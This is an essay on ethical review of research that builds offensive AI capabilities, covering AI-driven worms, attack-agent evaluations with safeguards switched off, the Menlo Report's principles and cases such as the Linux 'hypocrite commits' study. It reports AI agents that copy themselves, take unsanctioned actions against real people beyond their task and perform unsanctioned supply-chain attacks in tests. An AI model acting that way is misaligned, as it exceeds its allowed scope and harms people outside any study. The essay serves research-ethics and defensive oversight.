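# Ethical Review of Research That Builds Offensive AI Capabilities

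## What offensive AI research is and when it can be reviewed

Offensive AI research builds or measures an AI system's ability to attack computers or manipulate people. Universities, AI companies, security firms and government institutes do it, usually with the stated aim of helping defenders. Ethical review tends to start with a team asking to build an AI agent that can break into machines by itself, because the team thinks defenders will not take the threat seriously until they see a working example. The reviewer has to decide whether the team should go ahead, under what conditions, and what it may publish.

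*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, and this one used a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. The researchers, based mostly at the University of Toronto, ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. On average it gained control of about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20. Before releasing the paper, the researchers consulted their university and told several Canadian government bodies. They cut details that would help someone build malware, and they concluded that the benefits of doing and publishing the work outweighed the risks. They may well be right, but ethical review exists because people don't always judge their own projects well.

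### The basic terms

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal by itself. For example, an agent told to find out whether outsiders can reach a payroll server might run commands, read the results and try something else. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025), an audit whose revised text covers 54 papers on attack agents from 2023 to 2026, calls an agent offensive when the model itself selects and executes attacks on a target, even if a person approves each command. Including systems with human approval seems right for ethical review, because a person checking commands can catch accidents but won't stop the attack if they are a criminal who wants it to happen.

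A proof of concept is a working demonstration that something can be done, and is not meant for use. The Toronto worm, for example, was built with no means of hiding its activity and with features to contain its spread.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

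Evaluators often run such tests with some safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. For example, a model should refuse to write a program that steals passwords, and a separate filter may block the answer if it doesn't refuse. OpenAI describes its cyber safeguards as layers that train the model to refuse, screen its use with automatic classifiers, and later detect and disrupt abusers. CAISI disabled the outer layers on the American models because refusals would otherwise hide the full extent of what the models can do.

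That practice makes the results easy to misread, because what they show depends on whether the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files and run it outside its maker's control. A test without safeguards overstates what an ordinary customer can get from a closed model, but it fairly describes what anyone can already get from an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the maker of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often strip out the training that makes it refuse.

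### Four kinds of work

Reviewers meet at least four kinds of project under this heading, and each leaves something different behind.

Happe and Cito stress that anyone who obtains an attack agent built for research can use it against a victim who never consented, and that the agent becomes more dangerous as its underlying models improve, even if its developers do no further work. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) mention one existing attack agent whose success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that arrived around November 2025. A reviewer who approved that agent with the earlier models had approved something much weaker. Research of this kind includes the Toronto worm and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The latter is relevant both to people releasing AI worms on purpose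 and to the possibility that an AI agent might copy itself on its own initiative.

A capability evaluation produces a measurement, which is useful even if nobody outside the laboratory receives an attack tool. The larger danger is therefore that, during the test, a capable agent instructed to attack will reach something its operators did not intend it to reach.

Using AI to find new flaws produces knowledge of weaknesses in software that other people are running. This kind of research also has the clearest benefits. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla's account of using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the Firefox browser. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Whoever maintains the software can normally repair such a flaw, but no single maintainer can stop a general-purpose attack agent this way, because the agent does not depend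 on any single flaw.

Other studies test manipulation on people. Researchers might, for example, ask volunteers to talk with a chatbot instructed to change their minds about a charity, and measure whether they give more. Such a study produces a record of what happened to people, which puts it much closer to the work that ethics boards were set up to review. The law may also restrict it. Happe and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as limiting the use of AI agents for psychological profiling or for tricking staff during security tests, because the Act bans systems that manipulate people in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they doubt that the exemption would clearly cover an agent released as open source.

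A project that starts in one of these categories can move into another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a capability evaluation that the security firm Irregular carried out with OpenAI on real, current software and hardware. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. It also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system and one in a common browser. Irregular began reporting the flaws to those responsible and left the technical details out of its account. Anyone who approves an evaluation of a strong model on real products should expect it to find new flaws, and should ask beforehand whom the team will tell about them.

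### Why researchers do it

The most discussed reason for this research is to prepare defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that human defenders cannot keep up with attackers who use AI agents to try many targets in parallel profitably. It recommends that defenders run attack agents against their own systems to predict which weaknesses a real attacker would use.

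An earlier version of the argument shows that it can weaken as models improve. Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *LLMs as Hackers*, reasoned that criminals were already using language models, so nobody could contain the threat any more and defenders could only gain from understanding it. They released their prototypes, benchmarks and logs. They also reported that models small enough to run locally could not yet carry out the attack they studied. By June 2026 the Toronto worm was running on an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor. The decision to release may still have been sound, but it cannot be reversed, and one of the facts that made it easier to justify no longer holds.

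Another aim is to inform policy. Guan and colleagues say it was unclear whether an AI-driven worm was hypothetical or a near-term concern, and that governments needed to know. The AI Security Institute makes a similar case for measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It put the lag at 4 to 7 months for recent models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare.

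The most common reason given in the academic literature for building offensive AI is that security testing is expensive and skilled testers are scarce. Happe and Cito found some form of this reason in 39 of the 54 papers they audited (72%), and found preparing defenders mentioned in only 8 (15%). Happe and colleagues name preparing defenders as the field's main motive, even though two of the three also carried out the audit. The audit's counts are the better guide. The motive also affects what has to be published, because researchers can often warn defenders with evidence alone but must release the tool to give everyone cheap testing.

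### What attack agents can do in 2026

According to Happe and colleagues, language models in 2023 showed some potential for hacking but were awkward to connect to the necessary tools. During 2025, the better agents began to match junior penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report how they did it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network.

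The newest result is far stronger. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every run they completed, without human help. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

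| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |

The institute had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive said he had expected it to hold for a lot longer.

The institute ran the test with the cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company with alert defenders would be a harder target, but this test doesn't show how much harder.

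OpenAI itself rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's formal definition refers to hardened targets, and the evidence on those is more mixed. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the challenges in its top difficulty band. Some of the disagreement is probably due to differences in what each tester counts as hardened.

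The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released that April exceeded that trend. Criminal use has also moved beyond proof of concept. Happe and colleagues cite a ransomware operation in July 2026, the first on record that a language model carried out from start to finish.

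### Four points at which someone can intervene

Before the work starts, the researchers and the institution that employs them decide whether to go ahead. They also need the maker's cooperation if they want to use a closed model with its safeguards off. Only some projects go to an ethics board, the committee that reviews research in advance. Happe and Cito would involve one whenever a study includes people or other people's systems, or when the AI agent reaches its target over the public internet, since an accident could then affect someone unconnected with the study. Many reviewers take their criteria from the Menlo Report, a 2012 US statement of four ethical principles for research on computers and networks.

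Conditions are easiest to impose at this stage. One is to use an isolated network, as in Toronto. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a stricter setup. Language models simulated the whole setting, so nothing the tested model did could affect a real system, but this made the test somewhat less realistic.

**While the work runs**, whoever operates the experiment has the power to stop it, because hardly anyone else can see what is happening. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had set them, and it paused its highest-risk evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume, after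 the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. Like the institute, OpenAI decided for itself when its work was safe enough to continue, pausing a large training run and restarting it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

**When a finding must be reported**, the researchers again act first, because nobody else knows about it. If the finding is a flaw in a product, they usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling those who can fix it and publishing after they have had time to act. Once told, the product's maker controls how quickly the flaw is fixed. A finding about what AI can do in general has no obvious recipient. The Toronto team chose to tell the Canadian government and invited other governments to get in touch.

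**When the work is published**, the authors and their employer decide what to submit, and a conference decides what to accept. In 2026, all six security conferences that Happe and Cito examined reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. A preprint, which authors post online themselves, avoids that check. Guan and colleagues released theirs during peer review, so the redactions were settled before any conference or journal ruled on the paper. They have withheld the worm's code and are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request it. Under that arrangement, the university would keep making publication decisions after the paper is out, one applicant at a time.

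## The four principles of the Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) takes principles that a US commission wrote for medical and psychological experiments and applies them to research on computers and networks. Congress created the commission in 1974, partly because of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. The commission completed *The Belmont Report* in 1978. Its first principle, respect for persons, means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part and protecting those who can't decide. The second, beneficence, means avoiding harm and trying to do good. The third, justice, means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still bases its rules on human subjects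 on these principles.

### From medicine to computer networks

Computer scientists had little guidance of this kind in the 2000s. Some took over networks of hijacked computers to study spam. One team showed how to de-anonymise network data that another group had shared, and that group published a rebuke. Legal scholars warned that even recording network traffic for research might break US wiretapping law. *Ethics governance development* (Finn and Shilton, 2023) recounts what followed, using interviews with eleven of the people involved.

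The Department of Homeland Security funded a programme that helped researchers share network data, and in 2009 ethics workshops began alongside the programme's meetings. One participant remembered about 50 people at the early workshops, about 40 of them computer scientists and the rest mostly lawyers or members of ethics boards. Few ethicists took part, and social scientists, representatives of the public and the researchers behind the disputed studies were absent. Given its makeup, the group unsurprisingly borrowed an existing framework.

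To borrow from the Belmont Report, the Menlo group had to treat network data as data about people. Some computer scientists objected that they worked only with bytes. One participant answered that a medical researcher could equally say "I'm not working on a human, I'm just working with blood samples". The comparison is even more persuasive for attack agents, because testing a blood sample does nothing to the patient, whereas an agent can change a live record that someone's treatment depends on.

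The Menlo Report has no legal force. The Department of Homeland Security invited comments on a draft in December 2011, and the working group revised it in August 2012. According to Finn and Shilton, the department received 16 comments and never finished the process that could have produced a federal rule. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the department's official position, and it recommends no particular means of enforcement. A companion document by Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, works through 20 controversial cases. Both texts have had most of their influence through academic conferences, which began to require authors to discuss ethics.

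### Who could be affected

Before researchers apply any principle, the Menlo Report asks them to list everyone the project could help or hurt. The list should include criminals, because they also read published research.

Suppose a university team wants to know whether an AI agent could break into a hospital's booking system. The hospital gives the team a copy of the system to attack. Many other hospitals run the same commercial software. The team will tell the agent to find out whether an outsider could read or change appointments, and let it work out how.

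The obvious stakeholders are the hospital's patients and booking staff, the software company, and the other hospitals that use the product. In 2012 researchers could often identify stakeholders from a description of their method, since a program that records traffic on one network link affects the people who send data over that link. The hospital team can't do this because nobody knows what the agent will try, so it would do better to start from everything the agent could reach. If the copy can still text patients' phones, those patients are stakeholders too, even though nobody intends the agent to message them.

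### Respect for persons

Respect for Persons requires that people take part in research voluntarily and with informed consent. The researcher accurately describes the project and its risks, and each person can agree or decline, and can withdraw later. The Menlo Report extends the principle to people who are not the target of the research but are affected by it.

For network researchers in 2012 the main obstacle was numbers. Nobody can ask permission from the millions of people whose traffic crosses a major internet link, or from the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers. The group expected ethics boards to waive consent in many such cases, under existing US rules. Those rules set four conditions:

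- the research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
- the waiver does not adversely affect their rights and welfare;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without it;
- where appropriate, the subjects receive further information afterwards.

Consent to testing an attack agent is difficult even when there is only one person to ask, because the team can't accurately describe what will happen. It can describe the agent's goal, what the agent can reach, who will be watching and when they will stop it. Consent on those terms can still be meaningful, just as a patient can consent to exploratory surgery without knowing every step of the operation. But whoever consents is then relying on the agent's limits rather than a list of its actions, so the team should also explain how it has tested those limits.

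The hospital can agree to an attack on a copy of its system, but it's much less clear that it can agree for its patients. They gave their details to see a doctor, and a booking at a cancer or fertility clinic reveals a good deal about someone. *The Menlo Report* explicitly states that consent for one purpose does not cover another. The simplest solution is to fill the copy with invented patient records.

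### Beneficence

Researchers should do no harm, maximize probable benefits and minimize probable harms, and assess both systematically. *The Belmont Report* cites the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that one should not injure one person regardless of the benefits to others, but it accepts that finding out what is harmful may expose people to risk. The Menlo working group also did not require researchers to remove all risk, but it insisted that they count only benefits to society, and not personal benefits such as a publication.

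The Menlo Report gives the example of a researcher who runs live malicious software on a private machine to see how criminals control it. Despite several layers of protection, the software might infect someone else's computer. The report would have an ethics board compare that risk with what users already face every day from program crashes and malicious software. This is reasonable for software that is already circulating. The argument is much weaker for an AI agent, which may attack in a way that nobody has seen before, so an accident could expose people to a risk they don't already face.

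Trial runs also provide only limited evidence about how likely an accident is. If 50 independent runs pass without incident, the team can be 95% confident only that the chance of an incident is below about 6% per run. That figure applies only to the same model with the same tools and task, so a team that switches to a stronger model has to start again. Limiting the damage an agent could do is therefore a safer basis for approval than estimating its likely behavior.

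For the hospital, the benefit is finding weaknesses before criminals do. The worst plausible accident is that the agent alters the live system and patients miss their treatment, so the copy should have no connection to the live system and no way to contact patients. The working group also wants researchers to prepare for unlikely but severe harms, for example by listing people to notify. Here the list would include whoever is responsible for the hospital's computers overnight.

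In medical research, researchers may have to report a "serious adverse event" to the ethics board immediately, and the board can halt the study. The working group admitted that nobody was sure what would count as one in computer research. The hospital team can decide this beforehand, and a sensible rule would count any contact with a machine outside the copy, even if it does no damage.

### Justice

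The principle of justice grew out of medical research in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burdens and private patients got most of the benefit. For network research, the Menlo Report concludes that nobody should target people because they are convenient, or because of attributes unrelated to the research question, such as race, religion, wealth or technical competence. Researchers may choose participants because they are willing to cooperate and understand the risks, so a well-staffed teaching hospital that volunteers would be a fair choice.

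An agent complicates the selection of targets because, after the team selects the hospital, the agent chooses which of the systems it can reach to attack. An agent looking for an easy way in will tend to find the weakest system, which probably belongs to whoever has the least money for security. This is a reason, separate from the risk of damage, to keep the systems of everyone who hasn't volunteered out of its reach.

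The results also raise a problem of fairness. If the agent finds a flaw in the booking software, the volunteer hospital hears first and can protect itself, while a small rural hospital with the same product may take months to install a fix. The working group pointed out that attackers may exploit a published flaw faster than anyone can repair it. The team should therefore involve the software company early, so a fix can reach all its customers. But a fix doesn't stop the agent, so if criminals obtained the agent, hospitals that gained nothing from the study would still carry some of the risk.

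### Respect for law and public interest

The working group added this principle itself. Researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply to their work, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. Finn and Shilton interpret it as a compromise between participants who wanted to treat network data as data about human subjects and those who thought the law already protected people well enough. One lawyer in the group would have told researchers only to stay within the law.

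The worry in 2012 was mostly about privacy and surveillance law. An ethics board could waive consent, but the waiver did not protect researchers from laws that required it. One participant told Finn and Shilton that boards had sometimes approved research that might have broken the law.

A lawyer can check steps that researchers have planned, but an agent chooses its steps after the lawyer has been asked. The hospital team therefore needs written permission that covers whatever the agent might do inside the copy, and a barrier that keeps the agent from acting anywhere else. The team should also read the software licence, which may forbid security testing. It needs a complete log too, because it can't answer for actions it doesn't know about. The people who started the agent remain responsible for everything it does, including steps that none of them foresaw.

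The working group wanted researchers to document their methods and results and to make them available "responsibly", after weighing the risks and benefits. A team can therefore follow the principle without releasing its agent.

The wording also joins law and public interest, which can conflict. For example, the licence may forbid the team to tell anyone about a flaw that other hospitals urgently need to know about. *The Menlo Report* tells researchers in this position to have an "ethically defensible justification" and to accept the consequences. This advice is honest, but it leaves the decision to the researcher, who has the most to lose.

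### When the principles conflict

Suppose now that the invented patient records are too tidy. Real bookings contain duplicates, misspelt names and notes typed into the wrong box, and the team has good reason to think that some serious flaws appear only with such data. Testing on real records might protect several hundred thousand patients, and nobody outside the team would see the records. Beneficence seems to favour using them, but respect for persons counts against it, since the patients never agreed and the team can't realistically ask them all.

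One condition for waiving consent is that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. Here the researchers could still run a weaker test on invented records, so an ethics board should probably refuse the use of real ones. If invented records were useless, the case would be much harder, because *The Menlo Report* has no general rule for deciding which principle takes priority.

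Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, trace this kind of conflict to two traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialist ethics judges an action by its outcomes. Deontological ethics asks which duties people have and whose rights an action would violate. The Menlo principles draw on both. The paper, by two security researchers and a philosopher, sets out three dilemmas in which the two approaches give opposite answers:

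| Decision | Weighing consequences | Respecting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to reveal a flaw in a medical implant that nobody will ever exploit | Stay silent | Reveal it |
| Whether to study stolen job applications to check a hiring system for bias | Study them | Leave them alone |
| Whether a conference reviewer should break confidentiality to warn their employer of a flaw | Warn the employer | Keep the promise |

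In the first case, the implant adds ten years to a patient's life, but its maker has gone out of business and nobody can repair the flaw in it. Patients who learn of the flaw might be frightened into having the implant removed, so not telling them produces the better outcome. But patients have a right to make an informed choice about their own bodies, and on the deontological analysis they have that right even if most would rather not know.

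The stolen applications are more like the hospital's records. Many applicants have asked for their data to be deleted everywhere. Studying the data could help far more future applicants, but would use the people in the files merely as a means to that end.

Kohno and colleagues made these cases artificially simple, with only two options, certain outcomes and absolute duties. A real team could consult a regulator or look for a compromise, so the dilemmas are not evidence that ethics boards are usually deadlocked. They do show that better information won't settle every dispute, because the verdicts differ even though everyone has the same facts. Kohno and colleagues argue that a set of principles needs rules of priority for such conflicts. The waiver conditions are close to such a rule, since under them a large benefit to society can't make up for an adverse effect on the subjects' rights. But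 they cover only consent, so they don't help when, for example, openness conflicts with preventing harm.

*The Belmont Report* presents the principles as a guide to analysis and acknowledges that they cannot always "resolve beyond dispute particular ethical problems", so one can argue that they were never meant to produce verdicts. Kohno and colleagues also see ethical frameworks as guides to analysis. They have watched conference reviewers argue about whether a study was ethical without realising that some were weighing outcomes and others were defending rights. They propose a procedure called ethics modelling, in which researchers list everyone a decision could affect and what each of them has at stake. For each option, the researchers then record the benefits, the harms, and the rights it supports or violates, first assuming no attacker appears and then assuming one does.

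Applying the procedure to the hospital's records would show that if an attacker stole the team's files, the harm would fall on patients whom nobody had consulted. It might also prompt someone to suggest asking a few hundred patients to volunteer their records, which would give the team realistic data without overriding anyone. Many real conflicts probably have a similar solution. For those that don't, the reply is only partly satisfying, because two careful boards could apply the same four principles to the same project and reach opposite decisions. Kohno and colleagues also warn against choosing the outcome first and then finding a framework to justify it, which a written analysis makes easier to notice but can't prevent.

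The three dilemmas leave out uncertainty, but researchers who run an attack agent can't be sure what it will do. In another of the paper's scenarios, researchers know that an internet scan might crash other people's devices. They run it anyway to improve their chances of publication, and nothing crashes. They did nothing wrong if only actual outcomes matter, but they may well have if probable outcomes matter, and *The Menlo Report* refers to probable harms. By that standard, the fact that a team's agent stayed within bounds doesn't show that the team's precautions were adequate.

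The uncertainty is also a good reason to give consent and firm limits more weight than forecast benefits. A board can check whether the copy contains real patients' data, but an estimate of what an unpredictable agent will do is often close to a guess. This reason isn't decisive, because refusing a test could also harm the hospital's patients if criminals later find a flaw that the team would have found first.

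## Why ethics boards often do not review security experiments

In the United States, an ethics board only has to review research on human subjects. A study of real patient records normally counts, because the records contain private information about identifiable people. The hospital team used invented records, which don't describe anyone, so the board might well not have to review its project. Yet the attack agent is as capable as it would be with real records, and as dangerous to other hospitals if someone steals it.

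### The definition of a human subject

Researchers call the federal rules on human subjects the Common Rule, because many government departments have adopted the same text. The rules apply to research, which in the wording that Marshall University reproduces means a systematic investigation designed "to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Section 46.102, which Stanford's *Human Subject* quotes, defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher does at least one of the following:

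- gets information or biospecimens, such as blood, by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses them;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or biospecimens that can be linked to the person.

Interaction includes ordinary communication, so an email exchange counts. But the information must also be about the person, and in most offensive AI research it isn't. The Toronto researchers recorded which of their own 33 machines the worm took over. A capability evaluation produces information about a model, and a search for browser flaws produces information about the browser, even if millions of people use it. Under this definition, a board would review a study in which a chatbot persuades volunteers to give five dollars to charity, but probably not the worm experiment.

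The definition suits medicine and psychology, where the people most at risk are usually the people under study. In security research, the people most at risk are often outside the study. HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* acknowledges that the rules barely address them. Researchers must report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", and boards commonly consider harm to outsiders as an extension of their duties. But if a project has no subjects, the board may never see it.

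### Why boards leave out later misuse

Even when a board does review a project, the Common Rule limits what it may weigh. Under section 46.111(a)(2), the risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. The same clause states that the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility. There is a decent reason for this limit, since a board could otherwise block a study of prison sentences because its members disliked the reforms that might follow.

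The clause excludes much of what people worry about in offensive AI research. A board reviewing the charity study would consider whether the chatbot might upset the volunteers or cost them money, but not whether a fraudster might later use it on pensioners.

The exclusion is also somewhat lopsided, since boards count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but don't count its misuse against the study. University of Nevada, Reno's *370. Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits* partly corrects this by telling the university's board not to count long-range effects as benefits either.

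The clause arguably doesn't cover a released attack agent. Someone who downloads a working agent and runs it the next day is using a finished tool, and the effect is hardly long-range. This reading seems fair, but it gives a board little more to review, because the victims would not be subjects of the study and the clause requires the board to weigh only risks to subjects.

### Who the rules do not cover

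The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It therefore usually doesn't cover research that a company pays for itself, even if the research has human subjects. OpenAI or a security firm could run the charity study without consulting an ethics board. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for experiments with products it regulates, such as drugs, whoever pays for them. No equivalent agency regulates AI agents that attack computers.

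The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), a leading security conference, noted that ethics board decisions are mandatory for research on human subjects at American universities, but are not always required or even available elsewhere.

Where boards do exist, they may use much the same definition. In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University's *What Is a Human Subject* follows the American text almost word for word, so the worm would probably not be reviewed there either. Narayanan and Zevenbergen report in *No Encore for Encore?* that European data protection rules treat an IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet, as identifying a person, while HHS had taken no formal position for research on human subjects. A study that collects IP addresses may therefore raise a privacy question in Europe that an American board would not consider. But privacy law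 has little bearing on an attack agent that collects no personal data.

### The "hypocrite commits" study

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, runs on a large share of the world's servers and phones. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and developers called maintainers check it before adding it to the code. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get a flaw past the maintainers by hiding it in a small fix. They called such changes "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to the code).

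Wu and Lu (2020) describe the procedure in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*. They found three minor bugs in the kernel and wrote a short patch for each that would have introduced a more serious flaw. They emailed the patches without revealing who they were or that this was an experiment. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to use the patch, and supply a correct one. None of the flawed patches entered Linux. The researchers also studied 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs, which required no deception.

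The researchers did not consult their university's ethics board before the Linux experiment. They believed they were studying how Linux handles patches, not how individuals behave, and they collected no personal information. IEEE S&P accepted the paper on the recommendation of all four reviewers, whose scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up.

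The objections began in November 2020, when the researchers posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. Four outsiders working in security and privacy, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, asked the conference to reconsider the paper. The programme chairs told the researchers to put the matter to their ethics board. By 15 December, months after the experiment had ended, the board had decided that the study was not research on human subjects, and the conference kept the paper.

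The board's decision is hard to defend on the substance, though understandable. The researchers had certainly interacted with the maintainers, so the decision must have depended on whether the information was *about* them. Narayanan and Zevenbergen describe a test for such cases, proposed by the researcher Simson Garfinkel. The test is whether the experiment would still be useful if a random process, and not a human, had generated the data. This experiment would have been worthless, because accepting or rejecting each patch by coin toss reveals nothing about how well the Linux project's reviewers catch flaws. The researchers called what they studied a process, but it consisted largely of people reading code. The board may also have misunderstood the experiment, because the researchers had given it too little detail, as IEEE S&P later found.

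In April 2021 the same group sent Linux some poor patches from another project. The university maintains that the group sent these in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, banned the whole university from contributing. "I was not happy to have this pointed out to me after the fact," he said of the earlier experiment in Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*. The computer science department suspended the research on 21 April, the day its leaders say they learned the details. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reports that the foundation sent a letter calling on the university to identify every deliberately flawed patch, withdraw the paper, and ensure that future board reviews normally secured participants' consent. The researchers apologised the next day.

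Linux developers then rechecked 435 of the university's past contributions. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing, while most of the others had already been fixed or no longer mattered. Over 80 developers helped, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. It would be unfair to blame the experiment for all of this work, since the later patches prompted it and the check found real mistakes. The 39 faulty contributions are arguably better evidence than the experiment that bad patches get through, and as far as anyone knows, the people who wrote them weren't trying to deceive anyone.

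The programme committee reopened the case and published its statement on 6 May 2021. It objected that the researchers had deceived the maintainers, had not debriefed them, and had risked putting bugs into critical software. Members still disagreed about whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected. They thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have taught at least as much with far less risk of harm. They also found the evidence weak. The Linux maintainers had rejected the three flawed patches, but not necessarily because of the flaws, and the paper's description of the experiment was misleading in places. The researchers withdrew the paper while the chairs were planning a vote on retraction.

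The committee also admitted that its chairs had been wrong to suggest consulting the board so late, because researchers should have a decision before they begin. The university called the study "ill-conceived". The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now say that sending a patch is interacting with developers, who have agreed to receive only contributions made in good faith. An AI agent could repeat the experiment with thousands of patches, and a board that reasoned as Minnesota's did would still find no human subjects.

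### Encore

Encore (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) was a tool for finding out which websites governments block. The owner of an ordinary website added a line of code to a page. When someone opened the page, their browser tried in the background to load something from a site that might be blocked, and reported whether it had succeeded. Visitors did not agree to this, and most would not have noticed. Between May 2014 and January 2015, the researchers recorded 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

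The obvious danger was that a government might think a visitor had tried to read a banned site. The researchers became more cautious as they went along, partly because of advice from ethics experts at Oxford and elsewhere. Their timeline shows that the boards' answers stayed the same:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By February 2014 | In informal talks, Georgia Tech's board concludes that Encore does not involve human subjects |
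| March 2014 | Measurements begin, with a list of more than 300 web addresses |
| May 2014 | The researchers limit the tests to a few sites, for ethical reasons |
| September 2014 | Georgia Tech's board formally declines to review Encore |
| February 2015 | Princeton's board agrees that Encore does not involve human subjects |

The published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers already contacted routinely because many pages carried their buttons and videos. This restriction was a sensible precaution, but the researchers adopted it after the wider measurements had begun, and neither board had required it.

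Both boards reasoned that Encore collected no personally identifiable information. Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out that, on a narrow reading, the data was about censorship systems and not about the visitors. They add that whoever wrote the definition probably didn't foresee a study that would lead someone else, here a government censor, to collect data about a person. Garfinkel's test doesn't obviously help, because robots visiting websites at random would have served the researchers at least as well as people did, even though people, unlike robots, can be imprisoned.

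SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, accepted the paper in 2015 but printed a note from its programme committee above the abstract. Under the conference's rules, the committee would have rejected the paper unread if the researchers had not consulted their ethics boards, or if the boards had found the work unethical. The boards "did not flag the research as unethical", so the committee considered the paper. The committee said it endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments, and it wanted future guidelines to rule out exposing users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm" without informed consent.

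It was a mistake to treat the lack of an ethical objection from the boards as evidence that Encore was acceptable, because the boards had declined to review it. IEEE S&P made much the same mistake in 2020 when it kept the hypocrite commits paper. It treated a board's decision that the study was outside its remit as if it were a judgment about the study's ethics.

Burnett and Feamster accept that Encore could expose people to some risk, but they defend not asking for consent. They argue that explaining the technique to visitors in many languages would have been impractical, and that a visitor who had agreed could no longer claim ignorance if the authorities asked. Narayanan and Zevenbergen reply that a claim of ignorance may not protect anyone in a country without fair trials. Burnett and Feamster themselves say that nobody has reliable figures for the legal and safety risks, which was a good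 reason for someone independent to review the plan before March 2014.

### Should boards review more?

The argument for widening the boards' remit runs as follows:

1. Security research can seriously harm people who are not its subjects.
2. Someone independent of the researchers should assess that risk before the work starts.
3. At many universities, only the ethics board has the authority to do this.
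4. Boards should therefore review projects that could seriously harm people, whether or not they study those people.

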